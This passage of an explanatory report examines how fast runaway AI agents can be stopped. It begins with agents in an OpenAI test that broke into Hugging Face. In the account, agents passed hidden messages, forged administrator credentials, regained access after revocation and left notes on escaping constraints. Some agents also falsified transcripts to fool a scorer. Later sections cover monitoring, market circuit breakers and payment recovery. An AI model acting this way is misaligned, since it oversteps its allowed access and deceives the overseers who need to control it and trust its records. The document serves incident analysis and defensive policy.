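Training made the problem harder to remove. The model behind most of the attack was in training while the message board and the unauthorised internet access were available. OpenAI found that this model's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. After the restart, agents running on this model found another way to leave one another messages. Revoking a credential does not change what a model has learned, which illustrates why Gruetzemacher treats containment and removal of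 the threat as separate steps.

On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found signing material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

Finding every copy of the models took longer still. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family by July 23, but also that all training and use of that model ended on July 25. On July 29, it shut down another saved version it had since found. This was ten days after the alert, even though OpenAI was searching its own systems and had full authority over them.

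### The warnings did not reach the people who could act

OpenAI had evidence of the problem long before July 19. An internal team saw the message board and the unauthorised internet access in late May. The responders to the June 27 alert also found the board and recognised that agents were using the store to move through the network. But on July 5 and 6, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know the board existed or understand the significance of the messages. They were repairing a compromised piece of software and approved fixes for that problem.

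Reuters' sources described other early signs. They said that agents had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. Reuters could not establish whether these incidents were linked to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The June 27 decision is easier to understand given that the agents' task in ExploitGym was to attack software. Staff watching such a test would expect to see something that looks like an attack. A bank could have the same difficulty with an agent that makes payments. If the agent starts sending money to the wrong people, this may look much like its normal work.

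The time in the loss formula includes any delay after the first alert, because an alert is useful only once someone with the power to act understands what it means.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has expanded its chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software examines the reasoning a model writes out as it works and the actions it takes. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The people paged can end the experiment, and the 30-minute pause rule mentioned earlier applies to them.

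Under the new rule, staff have to pause unless they can show that nothing is wrong. That would have reversed the decision of June 27, when on-call staff let the test continue even though responders had confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI is also defining who may make such decisions, which should save time if staff would otherwise have to look for someone senior.

Under the rule, a pause 30 minutes after the July 19 alert would have come at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. However, staff connected the alert to ExploitGym only later, and a deadline for pausing helps only if responders know which activity to pause.

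Two further changes were still in development when OpenAI published its report. One would shut down a test automatically if the staff paged did not respond within a short time. The other would let staff stop every test of a given type, or every test using a given kind of agent, across the company. Automatic shutdown would not have helped on June 27, when staff responded but chose not to stop the test.

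OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, staff would have had an alert by early on July 10 at the latest, with ample time to pause the agents before the break-in. OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident in detail, and it may be too optimistic about an attack that looks different. The estimate also covers only the time of the alert, and staff would still have had to act on it.

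The monitoring depends on accurate records of what agents think and do. OpenAI found that its agents wrote very openly in their reasoning about trying to cheat, and that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer and made little effort to disguise their reasoning. An agent trying to fool a monitor might be harder to catch.

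Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that some researchers think stronger controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Even if the new process works perfectly, it allows up to 30 minutes for a notification and another 30 for a decision. In the hypothetical theft of $5 million a minute, the banks would lose $300 million in that hour.

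### Other intrusions by AI agents

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude models for espionage against roughly 30 organisations, and it confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, the company spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying those affected. It made the campaign public in November.

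In the Claude campaign, Anthropic could cut off the attackers directly because they were using accounts on its service. But it could ban only the accounts it had found, and the search took ten days. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien point out in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that people were directing Claude, even though it did most of the work autonomously. Those people could have tried to return with new accounts, whereas nobody at OpenAI was trying to keep the agents at Hugging Face running.

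In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios. The problem therefore extends beyond one company's test environment. But without detection and shutdown times, these intrusions add little evidence on how quickly agents can be stopped.

Criminals can move faster than OpenAI's agents did. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces part of an FBI notice dated November 13, 2026, which warns about ARTEX, an open-source program that uses a language model to automate most stages of a break-in. In some cases, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Hugging Face's intruder was active for 58 hours. The average intrusion may take longer than three hours, but a defence too slow for the fastest attacks will still let some through.

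The same notice lists financial services among the sectors attacked. In one campaign, financially motivated attackers stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. ARTEX's developer removed the original code from public view in October, but other people had already copied and adapted it. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

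PYMNTS's *FBI Warns AI Hackers Need Three Hours. Can Companies Stop Them?* (2026) reports that some companies need more than three hours just to approve an emergency shutdown. According to Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, the FBI has since recommended that companies cut off suspected intruders automatically, without waiting for a person to approve it, but require human approval for payments.

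Automatic blocking can hit the wrong party, however. In a follow-up notice of December 5, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), the FBI lists internet addresses that attackers have used but tells organisations to check them before blocking any. Hosting companies reassign addresses, so one that an attacker used last month may now belong to a legitimate business. "Super Intelligence" in the title means AI; the FBI uses the term because of an executive order, according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. Skinner also notes that the FBI announced no arrests and did not identify the people responsible.

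### What carries over to finance

OpenAI believes its agents were looking for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They were not trying to steal money, and they had no need to stay hidden inside a bank. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result. A thief with the same access could have done far more harm in 58 hours.

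The agents were also easy to notice. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's count of about 17,600 actions in four and a half days. Most failed, and each failure gave the defenders another chance to detect the attack. At OpenAI, agents overloaded a server and caused the outage that led to the first revocation. An agent designed for theft could work more slowly and make fewer mistakes, so it might take longer to detect.

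Banks, however, watch their systems more closely than many companies do. They screen payments for fraud, reconcile their accounts and employ people to investigate discrepancies. Missing money is also easier to notice than copied data, because the totals no longer match and customers complain. A large bank is very unlikely to take 54 days to respond to repeated unauthorised transfers. But an intruder may spend days inside a bank's other systems before sending any payments, and fraud checks on payments would not detect that activity.

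A bank may need this advantage because it can have much less time. The bank in the earlier example had 100 minutes to stop a theft of $5 million a minute, while OpenAI took 334 minutes on July 19 to get from an alert to the first shutdowns. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that a similar breach could have more serious consequences at a bank, among other places, and argues that preventing one will require monitoring in close to real time.

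Requiring human approval for large or unusual payments would give a bank more time, since money waiting for approval is not yet lost. This would not work for most automated trading, because programs send orders much faster than a person could approve them.

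## Can market safeguards stop a runaway trading agent?

Stock and futures markets use automatic checks because orders arrive too fast for people to review. Faulty trading programs caused expensive accidents long before language models were used for trading, and regulators have tightened the checks over time. Some checks act on a single firm's orders, while others act on prices regardless of who is trading.

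### Checks on orders and checks on prices

Most investors have to go through a broker to place orders on an exchange. In the United States, Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, makes brokers responsible for controlling the orders that enter the market through them, including those from customers' own programs. As the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains, a broker needs systems that block any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. The systems must also block orders with an unreasonable price or size and orders that look like duplicates. The rule generally requires the broker to control these systems, so a customer's agent cannot raise its own limit.

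Futures are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's rule *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* requires U.S. futures exchanges to run pre-trade risk controls on all electronic orders.

EU law also requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch, which must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders on every exchange immediately. The requirement is in RTS 6, the technical standards for algorithmic trading under MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets. A firm's monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, but the firm decides when to use the switch. Exchanges can also cancel a firm's unexecuted orders, for example if the firm has lost its connection. Neither kind of cancellation affects completed trades, so the firm keeps the resulting positions.

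The next safeguards respond to prices. U.S. exchanges block trades in a stock at prices too far from its average over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the limits are 5% above and below that average for most of the day. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses on all exchanges for five minutes.

Circuit breakers halt the whole stock market when the S&P 500, an index of large U.S. companies, falls far enough below its previous close. A fall of 7% or 13% halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), the first two thresholds can each cause only one halt a day and do not apply from 3:25 p.m. on. An agent that drove prices down in the last 35 minutes of trading would therefore face only the 20% threshold.

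Exchanges can also cancel a trade afterward if its price was clearly erroneous, meaning too far from a reference price such as the last normal trade.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in U.S. shares. On August 1, 2012, the program that sent its orders to exchanges malfunctioned. While handling 212 small customer orders, the program sent millions of unintended orders, resulting in 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In another 74 companies, it had sold $3.15 billion more in shares than it had bought. Knight lost over $460 million on these positions.

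The SEC traced the malfunction to an installation error a few days earlier. A technician had put new code on seven of eight servers and missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused an old setting, and on the eighth server that setting switched the old function on. The function was originally able to stop sending orders once a customer's order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted the filled shares and did not retest the function, so the server kept sending orders after the customer's order was filled.

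Staff had warnings from about 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began sending a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned the old function by name. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that Knight used to hold unmatched trades. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the position came from. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

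Knight also had no procedure for when employees should disconnect a faulty system. The technology team tried to find the error while the program kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function there too and made the problem worse.

At a constant rate, Knight lost about $10.2 million a minute, roughly twice the rate in the earlier hypothetical theft. At that rate, stopping the program after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million and saved about $409 million. The real saving could have been larger, since the mistake with the seven servers probably made the later minutes more expensive. But Knight would still have had to get rid of the shares after stopping the program, and its loss also depended on the prices it got for them.

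An automatic limit could have worked much faster than any employee. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the trades piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions totalled $6.65 billion, or about $148 million per minute of trading. If they grew evenly and all went through that account, they passed the limit in less than a second.

Rule 15c3-5 had applied to Knight for about a year by then. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, without considering what would happen if the order-sending program malfunctioned. Knight even had a system that automatically shut down certain strategies in one trading group based on their profits and losses. The SEC announced a $12 million settlement with Knight in the first case it brought under the rule.

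### One faulty agent, or one agent with many accounts

Pre-trade limits suit a single firm's faulty AI agent well because they block an order without anyone having to notice a problem or work out why the agent placed it. But they only work if every order has to pass through them. Knight's controls against erroneous orders came earlier in its systems than the faulty program, which had few controls of its own. A firm that lets an agent modify its trading software would have to keep the limits on a separate system, as with any other kill switch.

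Agents that can transfer money need limits on transfers as well. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) describes a trading bot that sent $250,000 instead of a small tip. A cap on each transfer could have prevented that, but a halt in share trading would not have.

Even a firm that stays solvent can disrupt the market. In 37 of the stocks that Knight traded by mistake, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by over 10%. Other investors bought and sold at those prices. Capital limits protect the firm and its creditors, but they may be far too high to protect the price of a small company's shares.

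Using several accounts weakens the limits further. An agent that trades through ten brokers, each of which lets it hold $50 million of shares, can build a $500 million position without exceeding any broker's limit. Rule 15c3-5 requires each broker to add up a customer's activity through that broker, but not through the other nine. If a thief's agent uses a thousand stolen accounts, even a single broker may see a thousand separate customers. The European kill switch has a similar limitation because it cancels only one firm's orders.

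Price bands work however many accounts an agent uses, but only a large, sudden price move triggers them. An agent could push a share's price up by 4% and sell at the higher price without reaching the 5% band. Since the band follows the average of recent prices, the agent could also move the price much further if it went slowly. Exchanges and regulators look for such patterns, but they may not find them until after the agent has sold.

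An agent may also look for a way around a block. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face switched to another channel when defenders closed one. If a trading agent with accounts at several brokers did the same, it would send a rejected order through another broker, and the trade would still happen even though the first broker had done everything the rule requires.

### What a five-second pause did in May 2010

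In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, U.S. share prices dropped 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of the two regulators' joint report. Prices had already fallen more than 4% from the previous day because of worries about European government debt, and investors were placing fewer orders to buy.

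At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms, which use fast computers and hold positions only briefly, bought many of the first contracts. They soon began reselling them, often to one another, which raised the trading volume and made the program sell faster. The program finished in about 20 minutes, whereas a similar earlier sale by the same company took over five hours.

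Between 2:41 and 2:45:27, the E-Mini lost more than 5%. By then, waiting buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. Donohue (2010), who ran CME Group, the owner of the exchange where the E-Mini trades, reports in *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* that at the end of the decline the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, with the last six points lost in five milliseconds. That final drop came from stop orders, which automatically sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price low enough to activate the next stop order.

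At 2:45:28, the exchange's software detected the danger and paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter orders, but the exchange did not carry them out. Buyers came back during the pause. Trading resumed at a slightly higher price, and the E-Mini gained more than 40 points, or almost 4%, in the next three minutes.

The selling program kept running after the pause, until about 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so more than half of its sales came afterwards, while prices were rising. The market could absorb them once it had enough buyers again. Donohue had a commercial reason to praise the exchange's software, but the regulators also concluded that the pause gave traders time to reassess and programs time to reset. With only one such event, it is hard to know whether prices would have started rising without the pause.

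Individual shares kept falling after the E-Mini recovered. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in the consulting company Accenture at 2:46:10, but other exchanges had no matching rule and brokers sent orders there instead. At 2:47:54, Accenture shares traded for one cent. The market-wide circuit breakers did not trigger because the rules then in force required a 20% fall at that hour, and the Dow Jones index had fallen by just under 10%.

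That evening, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from earlier levels. Most investors who had sold at, for example, 20% below the earlier price had to accept the loss. A 60% cutoff would also do little to help a firm in Knight's position, since its trades moved most of the affected shares by 10% or less. Regulators later clarified the cancellation rules, introduced single-share trading pauses on every exchange, and lowered the thresholds for market-wide halts to today's levels.

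### When many firms' agents sell together

The flash crash also shows how firms' own kill switches can make a fall worse. Market makers are firms that continually offer both to buy and to sell. When the E-Mini plunged, many of their systems automatically stopped trading so that staff could check for bad data and excessive risk. Stopping was prudent for each firm, but with so many gone, some shares had almost no buyers left. If a warning about a faulty AI model led many firms to switch off their trading agents at once, the market could lose its buyers in the same way.

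Suppose that hundreds of firms' agents read the same news and start selling. Each agent may be within its limits and doing what its operator wants. If so, brokers have no grounds to block the orders, and firms have no faulty agent to stop. The price bands and circuit breakers are the only safeguards likely to act.

Market-wide circuit breakers had their biggest test in March 2020, when the pandemic set off four halts in ten days, all at the 7% threshold.

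| Date | Time the index crossed 7% | Index at the close, against the previous close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group was made up of the U.S. stock exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, with advisers from large financial firms. It concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without causing harm. But on three of the four days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. Investors were selling because of the pandemic, and the 15-minute halts did not remove that reason to sell.

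A halt might be more useful if agents were selling because of a mistake, such as a false report that a bank had failed. The bank would have 15 minutes to deny the report, and firms would have time to correct their agents' instructions. A halt would also give staff at a firm like Knight time to find a fault without new share trades adding to the loss. But bonds and currencies trade mostly outside the exchanges that these halts cover, so agents could keep selling them.

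### Can an approaching halt speed up selling?

Investors who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts, to avoid being stuck with falling shares. Their sales then push the market towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) studied it with a mathematical model of a market with a circuit breaker. As prices in the model approach the threshold, they swing more and trading surges, which makes a halt more likely. The paper also found support for these predictions in market data.

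The main replies come from studies of the March 2020 halts. The WFE, the trade association for the world's exchanges, found from detailed trade and quote records that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts and that selling pressure eased, on average, afterwards. The WFE's members run circuit breakers, so it is not neutral. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* also finds that the halts helped on balance. Prices became more volatile right after trading resumed, but investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest.

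The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy took a more mixed view of the same events. Price falls seemed to accelerate towards the threshold, as the magnet effect would predict. But the New York Stock Exchange reported that on three of the four days, the market then stayed near the 7% level for most of the session. Bad news can also make price falls accelerate, and nobody can observe what would have happened on those days without a circuit breaker.

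China had a worse experience with its market-wide circuit breakers, which triggered on January 4 and 7, 2016, and were then suspended by its regulator. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that they failed to stabilise the market and contributed to larger price swings. The thresholds were close together, with a short halt at 5% and the end of trading for the day at 7%. After the first halt, investors had good reason to fear they would soon be unable to sell. The gap between the first two U.S. thresholds is three times as wide, and the second also leads to only a 15-minute halt.

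Price limits on single shares seem less likely to cause a rush. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) examined intraday trading and found a cooling-off effect, the opposite of a magnet effect, as shares neared their daily price limits. It was stronger when prices were falling. In a computer simulation, *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found that limits and halts were about equally good at preventing a fall caused by erroneous orders if they used the same price range and time period. It cautions that real prices often fall for other reasons, and that a circuit breaker tied to an index can sometimes cause a sharp fall.

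These findings support keeping the U.S. circuit breakers, but they come from markets where people and older kinds of programs traded. An AI agent can know the exact thresholds and watch the index continuously. If operators tell many such agents to avoid getting stuck in a halt, the agents might sell earlier and more uniformly than people did in 2020.

### Markets without a common halt

Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock on many exchanges in different countries, and no circuit breaker covers them all. If one exchange stops trading, an agent with accounts on others can keep trading there. Stock exchanges had a milder form of this problem in 2010, when orders for Accenture moved to markets that had not paused, and they fixed it by agreeing to pause together. Crypto exchanges have no shared regulator that could make them do the same.

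Some crypto trading does not involve a company. On a decentralised exchange, a program stored on a blockchain swaps one token for another whenever somebody sends it a valid instruction. Its creators may have kept the power to pause it. If they gave that power up, the agent's operator can still stop the agent, but nobody can close the market to it. The operator could keep only a small amount of money in the agent's account, which limits the loss much as a broker's capital limit does.

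### A market-wide kill switch for faulty AI

In the June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether regulators need new guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a "market meltdown". Breeden raised this as a question for research and did not propose a specific design. Trading firms were then using autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work, such as research, but Breeden thought this could change quickly.

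Other officials at the Bank of England have since voiced similar concerns. In September, Bailey called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026). In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, warned that trading agents could collude, make price swings larger and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee's November assessment considered what could happen when agents at different institutions react to similar information.

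An AI kill switch would need a different trigger from a circuit breaker, which reacts only to prices. Someone would have to establish, perhaps within minutes, that AI models were at fault and which orders came from them. European rules already require firms to mark orders that come from algorithms and to identify the algorithm, but the rules were not written to show which AI model, if any, the algorithm uses. A trading program may also use a language model only to interpret the news, while ordinary code places the orders.

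If AI agents did much of the market making, using the switch on only those agents could also leave other traders without buyers, as in 2010. Stopping all trading would avoid that, but existing circuit breakers already do much the same. The switch would improve on them mainly if officials could identify the fault before prices had fallen by 7%.

Researchers first need to know whether AI agents would sell together. In *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, Bruce (2026) reported in April that the Bank was working with other countries on tests of "herding", in which traders follow one another or react in the same way. One such effort is Project Logos, a joint project of the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks.

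BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated financial market in which agents based on language models act as portfolio managers. Researchers will compare them with managers that follow fixed rules, and will record how the agents interpret information, allocate their money and respond to constraints over time. Controlled conditions should let researchers change one factor at a time and see whether the agents' decisions become more alike. The researchers also plan to study what happens under stress and whether interventions can change the agents' behaviour, according to a BIS project poster.

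BIS lists the project as ongoing and has published no results. The simulation could show whether agents tend to make the same investments and sell them for the same reasons. It may reveal less about a crash that unfolds in seconds, because portfolio managers decide what to hold, while the flash crash depended heavily on how fast programs carried out their orders. The results also depend on the instructions researchers give the agents, and trading firms are unlikely to publish theirs.

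## What can be undone after the money has moved?

Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 share trades on the evening of the flash crash, but payment systems have no similar way to reverse a theft. Switching off the agent does not undo payments that have already reached settlement finality, so the victim has to recover the money from whoever holds it now.

Finality prevents a payment system from reversing a transfer on its own. It does not give a thief the right to the money, so the victim can still sue for it. Banks and businesses want finality because they act on incoming payments quickly. A car dealer, for example, needs to know that a payment will stand before handing over the keys. If payment systems reversed stolen transfers days later, much of the loss would fall on people who had nothing to do with the theft.

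The victim's bank can send a recall, which asks the recipient's bank to return the payment. The recipient's bank can place a hold, which keeps the money in the account briefly while staff check it. A freeze lasts longer and often requires an order from a court or the police. All three work only on money that is still in the account, so thieves move it on as fast as they can. With each move, the victim has to persuade another institution to act.

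### From card payments to blockchains

| Payment type | When it becomes final | What can stop it or bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Card | The shop gets approval in seconds and its money usually within a few days | The card issuer can decline the payment; the cardholder can dispute it later, often for up to 120 days |
| Batch transfer (ACH in the United States) | The same or the next business day | The bank can withdraw it before the batch settles; afterwards, the rules allow reversals for a few kinds of error, within five business days |
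| Large-value transfer (Fedwire) | When the Federal Reserve credits the receiving bank, often almost at once | A recall, which needs the recipient's consent, or a court order |
| FedNow (United States) | Within seconds, at any hour | The receiving bank can delay crediting a suspicious payment; it can refuse a recall |
| EU instant transfer | Within ten seconds, at any hour | The sender's bank can reject it beforehand; a recall for fraud is possible for 13 months but normally needs the recipient's consent |
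| Pix (Brazil) | Within seconds, at any hour | The receiving bank can hold some suspicious payments for up to 72 hours; a special return mechanism blocks money still in the accounts |
| Blockchain transfer | After about 13 minutes on Ethereum; by convention, after about an hour on Bitcoin | Nothing in the payment system itself; some tokens have an issuer that can freeze them |

Cards give the victim the most protection, but a successful dispute takes the money from the shop, not the thief. If an agent buys phones with stolen card numbers, the thief keeps the phones and the shop often bears the loss.

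With batch transfers, the delay before settlement is more useful than the right to reverse a payment afterwards. A bank that discovers a fraudulent file at 3 p.m. may be able to cancel it before the batch goes out. After settlement, consumers can dispute unauthorized withdrawals from their accounts. But an agent with a company's payment credentials would probably send money out rather than withdraw it from other people's accounts, and the receiving bank then decides whether to return it.

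The instant payment systems never close. FedNow, the U.S. central bank's system, has allowed payments of up to $10 million since November 2025, though banks can set lower limits for their customers. At that limit, an agent could send $50 million in five payments.

EU banks must also check that the recipient's name matches the account number before sending a transfer. This helps when a criminal has put a different account number on a real supplier's invoice, but not when a thief enters the real name of someone hired to receive the money.

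### How a long weekend cost Bangladesh Bank $81 million

In February 2016, hackers broke into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank and sent payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which holds much of the central bank's foreign currency. U.S. prosecutors blame North Korea and put the attempted theft at about $951 million, according to Radio Free Asia's *US Charges Three North Korean Spies for Attempted Cybertheft of $1.3B Worldwide*. About $850 million never left the account, but the hackers moved $20 million to Sri Lanka and $81 million to the Philippines.

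Most of the timing details come from the complaint that Bangladesh Bank (2019) filed in New York against Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), the Philippine bank that received the $81 million. RCBC contests the claims. According to the complaint, the hackers sent 36 orders on the evening of Thursday, February 4, Bangladesh time. The New York Fed rejected 35 because they did not name an intermediary bank. The hackers corrected and resent 34. Four of these went through, and all $81 million left in 36 minutes.

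The $20 million came back because employees of a Sri Lankan bank looked at the payment before releasing it. It was unusually large, and the word "Foundation" in the recipient's name was misspelled as "Fundation".

The hackers chose a date that left the two banks without a shared working day until Tuesday, February 9. Bangladesh's weekend is Friday and Saturday, the Philippines' is Saturday and Sunday, and RCBC was also closed on Monday for the Chinese New Year. The hackers' software also deleted records and disabled the printer that normally produced paper copies of the orders.

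RCBC could still have held most of the money. On Friday afternoon, one of its managers noticed millions of dollars arriving in accounts that had been empty for almost nine months. The bank placed a hold on the accounts at around 7 p.m., but a senior executive had it lifted by 7:30, after the branch manager told colleagues that the customers were wealthy and expected the transfers.

On Monday evening, Manila time, Bangladesh Bank asked RCBC to stop the payments and freeze the accounts. RCBC was not logged on to SWIFT, the network that carries such messages, and read the requests at 9:11 a.m. on Tuesday. Between 10:24 and 11:37 that morning, about $58.2 million left the accounts. RCBC placed a new hold at 3:31 p.m., when the accounts contained $68,335.63. If these times are right, a hold at 9:11 would have saved 72% of the $81 million, even though the payments had settled five days earlier.

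Much of the money stayed in other accounts at RCBC for a while, but Bangladesh Bank alleges that RCBC did not freeze those accounts and exchanged some of the money into pesos. The money eventually disappeared into casinos.

Reuters' *Bangladesh retrieves a fifth of $81 million stolen in cyber heist* reported that Philippine authorities handed over $15.25 million later in 2016. RCBC itself had returned only $68,000, according to The New Nation. That figure matches the amount left when the bank placed the second hold. In August 2026, Daily Observer put the missing amount at about $66.4 million.

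Trying to recover the money through the courts has taken much longer than stealing it. In September 2025, a court in Dhaka ordered the seizure of $81 million from RCBC, Dhaka Tribune reported, but Bangladeshi investigators could not say how soon they might recover the money or whether RCBC had acknowledged the order. Bangladesh Bank's New York case against RCBC was still open in January 2026, when the judge granted RCBC's unopposed request to keep some documents secret (*Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp*, New York Supreme Court, 2026).

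### Five hours of instant payments in Brazil

The Bangladesh Bank thieves needed a weekend because the stolen money passed through several banks before anyone could spend it, but thieves who used Pix in 2025 needed only a night. They attacked through C&M Software, which connects smaller Brazilian financial institutions to the central bank's payment systems.

Apura Cyber Intelligence's *Multi Million Dollar Attack on the Brazilian Financial System* (2025) reconstructs the theft from police statements and press reports. A junior developer at C&M accepted about $1,000 for login details and about $2,000 more for entering commands that gave the thieves remote access. The thieves then appear to have obtained the digital keys that C&M's clients used to sign their payments. The central bank's instant-payment system accepted the orders because the signatures were genuine and the accounts had money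 in them. The system leaves fraud checks to the sending institution.

The hardest-hit institution was BMP Money Plus, which provides banking services to other financial companies. The first fraudulent transfer left its account at the central bank at 2:03 a.m. on Monday, June 30. At 4:00, an employee of another bank phoned to report a transfer of R$18 million (about $3.3 million) from BMP. An executive at BMP contacted C&M an hour later, and the last transfer left at 7:04. By then BMP had lost R$541 million (about $97 million) in 166 payments. If the money left at a steady rate, about $59 million of it left after the phone call.

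The central bank disconnected C&M the same day. According to Correio Braziliense's *Hacker desviou até R$ 1 bi* (2025), it ordered the company to cut its client institutions' access to the systems C&M operated. This prevented more thefts by the same route but also disrupted Pix at almost 300 institutions. C&M partly resumed service on July 3, with Pix transfers allowed only on weekdays from 6:30 a.m. to 6:30 p.m. The central bank now lists the company as "in orderly wind-down", according to BTW Media's *Pix after hours*.

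BMP said it had recovered about $29 million by July 3, or 30% of its loss. C&M said it had recovered some money through the Pix return mechanism. More than half of the money stolen from BMP had gone to accounts at a single small payment company, Soffy, so a quick hold there could have greatly reduced the loss. The central bank suspended Soffy and six other institutions from Pix, but did not begin until July 3.

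Some crypto businesses reacted sooner. The head of two trading platforms said the platforms had noticed unusual purchases at 12:18 a.m., almost two hours before money began leaving BMP, and had automatically tightened their checks. Another provider blocked suspicious purchases and warned BMP. In mid-July, police recovered about $1 million in crypto, and a court ordered a freeze on nearly $6 million more.

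The total theft was larger than BMP's share. Grecchi (2025), in *Operação dá novo golpe nas finanças do PCC*, reports a Federal Police figure of R$813 million (roughly $150 million) and orders to block up to R$640 million in assets. The authorities may find much less than that limit.

Brazil has since strengthened the return mechanism. The original version could block money only in the first account that received it, which thieves often empty within minutes. The new version follows the money into later accounts. *MED 2.0*, a Banco Central do Brasil presentation on the change, lists aims that include recovering more money, identifying the accounts involved and making fraud more expensive. The new version still can't recover money that has left the banking system, for example as cryptocurrency.

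### Payments that pass every check

A recall also depends on someone realising the payment was fraudulent. In November 2026, CERT-In, India's national agency for responding to cyberattacks, warned that attackers using AI had caused unauthorised payments at banks, other financial companies and firms that handle government-linked payments. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that the attackers changed business records or approval settings, then let the victims' own systems make the payments. The payments followed established procedures and set off no alerts.

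Locking out the agent may not stop the losses. If it has replaced a supplier's bank details, the company will keep paying the thief every month until someone checks the record against an independent source. CERT-In identified weaknesses in this kind of checking. The supplier may not complain about an unpaid invoice until weeks after the money has gone.

In a separate campaign against Indian targets, AI tools cut the time from break-in to final damage from days to a few hours, CERT-In found. Another Indian government agency reported unauthorised transactions worth tens of millions of rupees or more. CERT-In did not say how much the victims of the altered records had lost or who was responsible. Neither agency's reported findings show how much the victims recovered.

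### Who can freeze stolen crypto?

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. Anyone who has the secret key to an address can move the coins held at that address. The network accepts a correctly signed transfer even if the signer stole the key, and no bank is involved on the receiving side.

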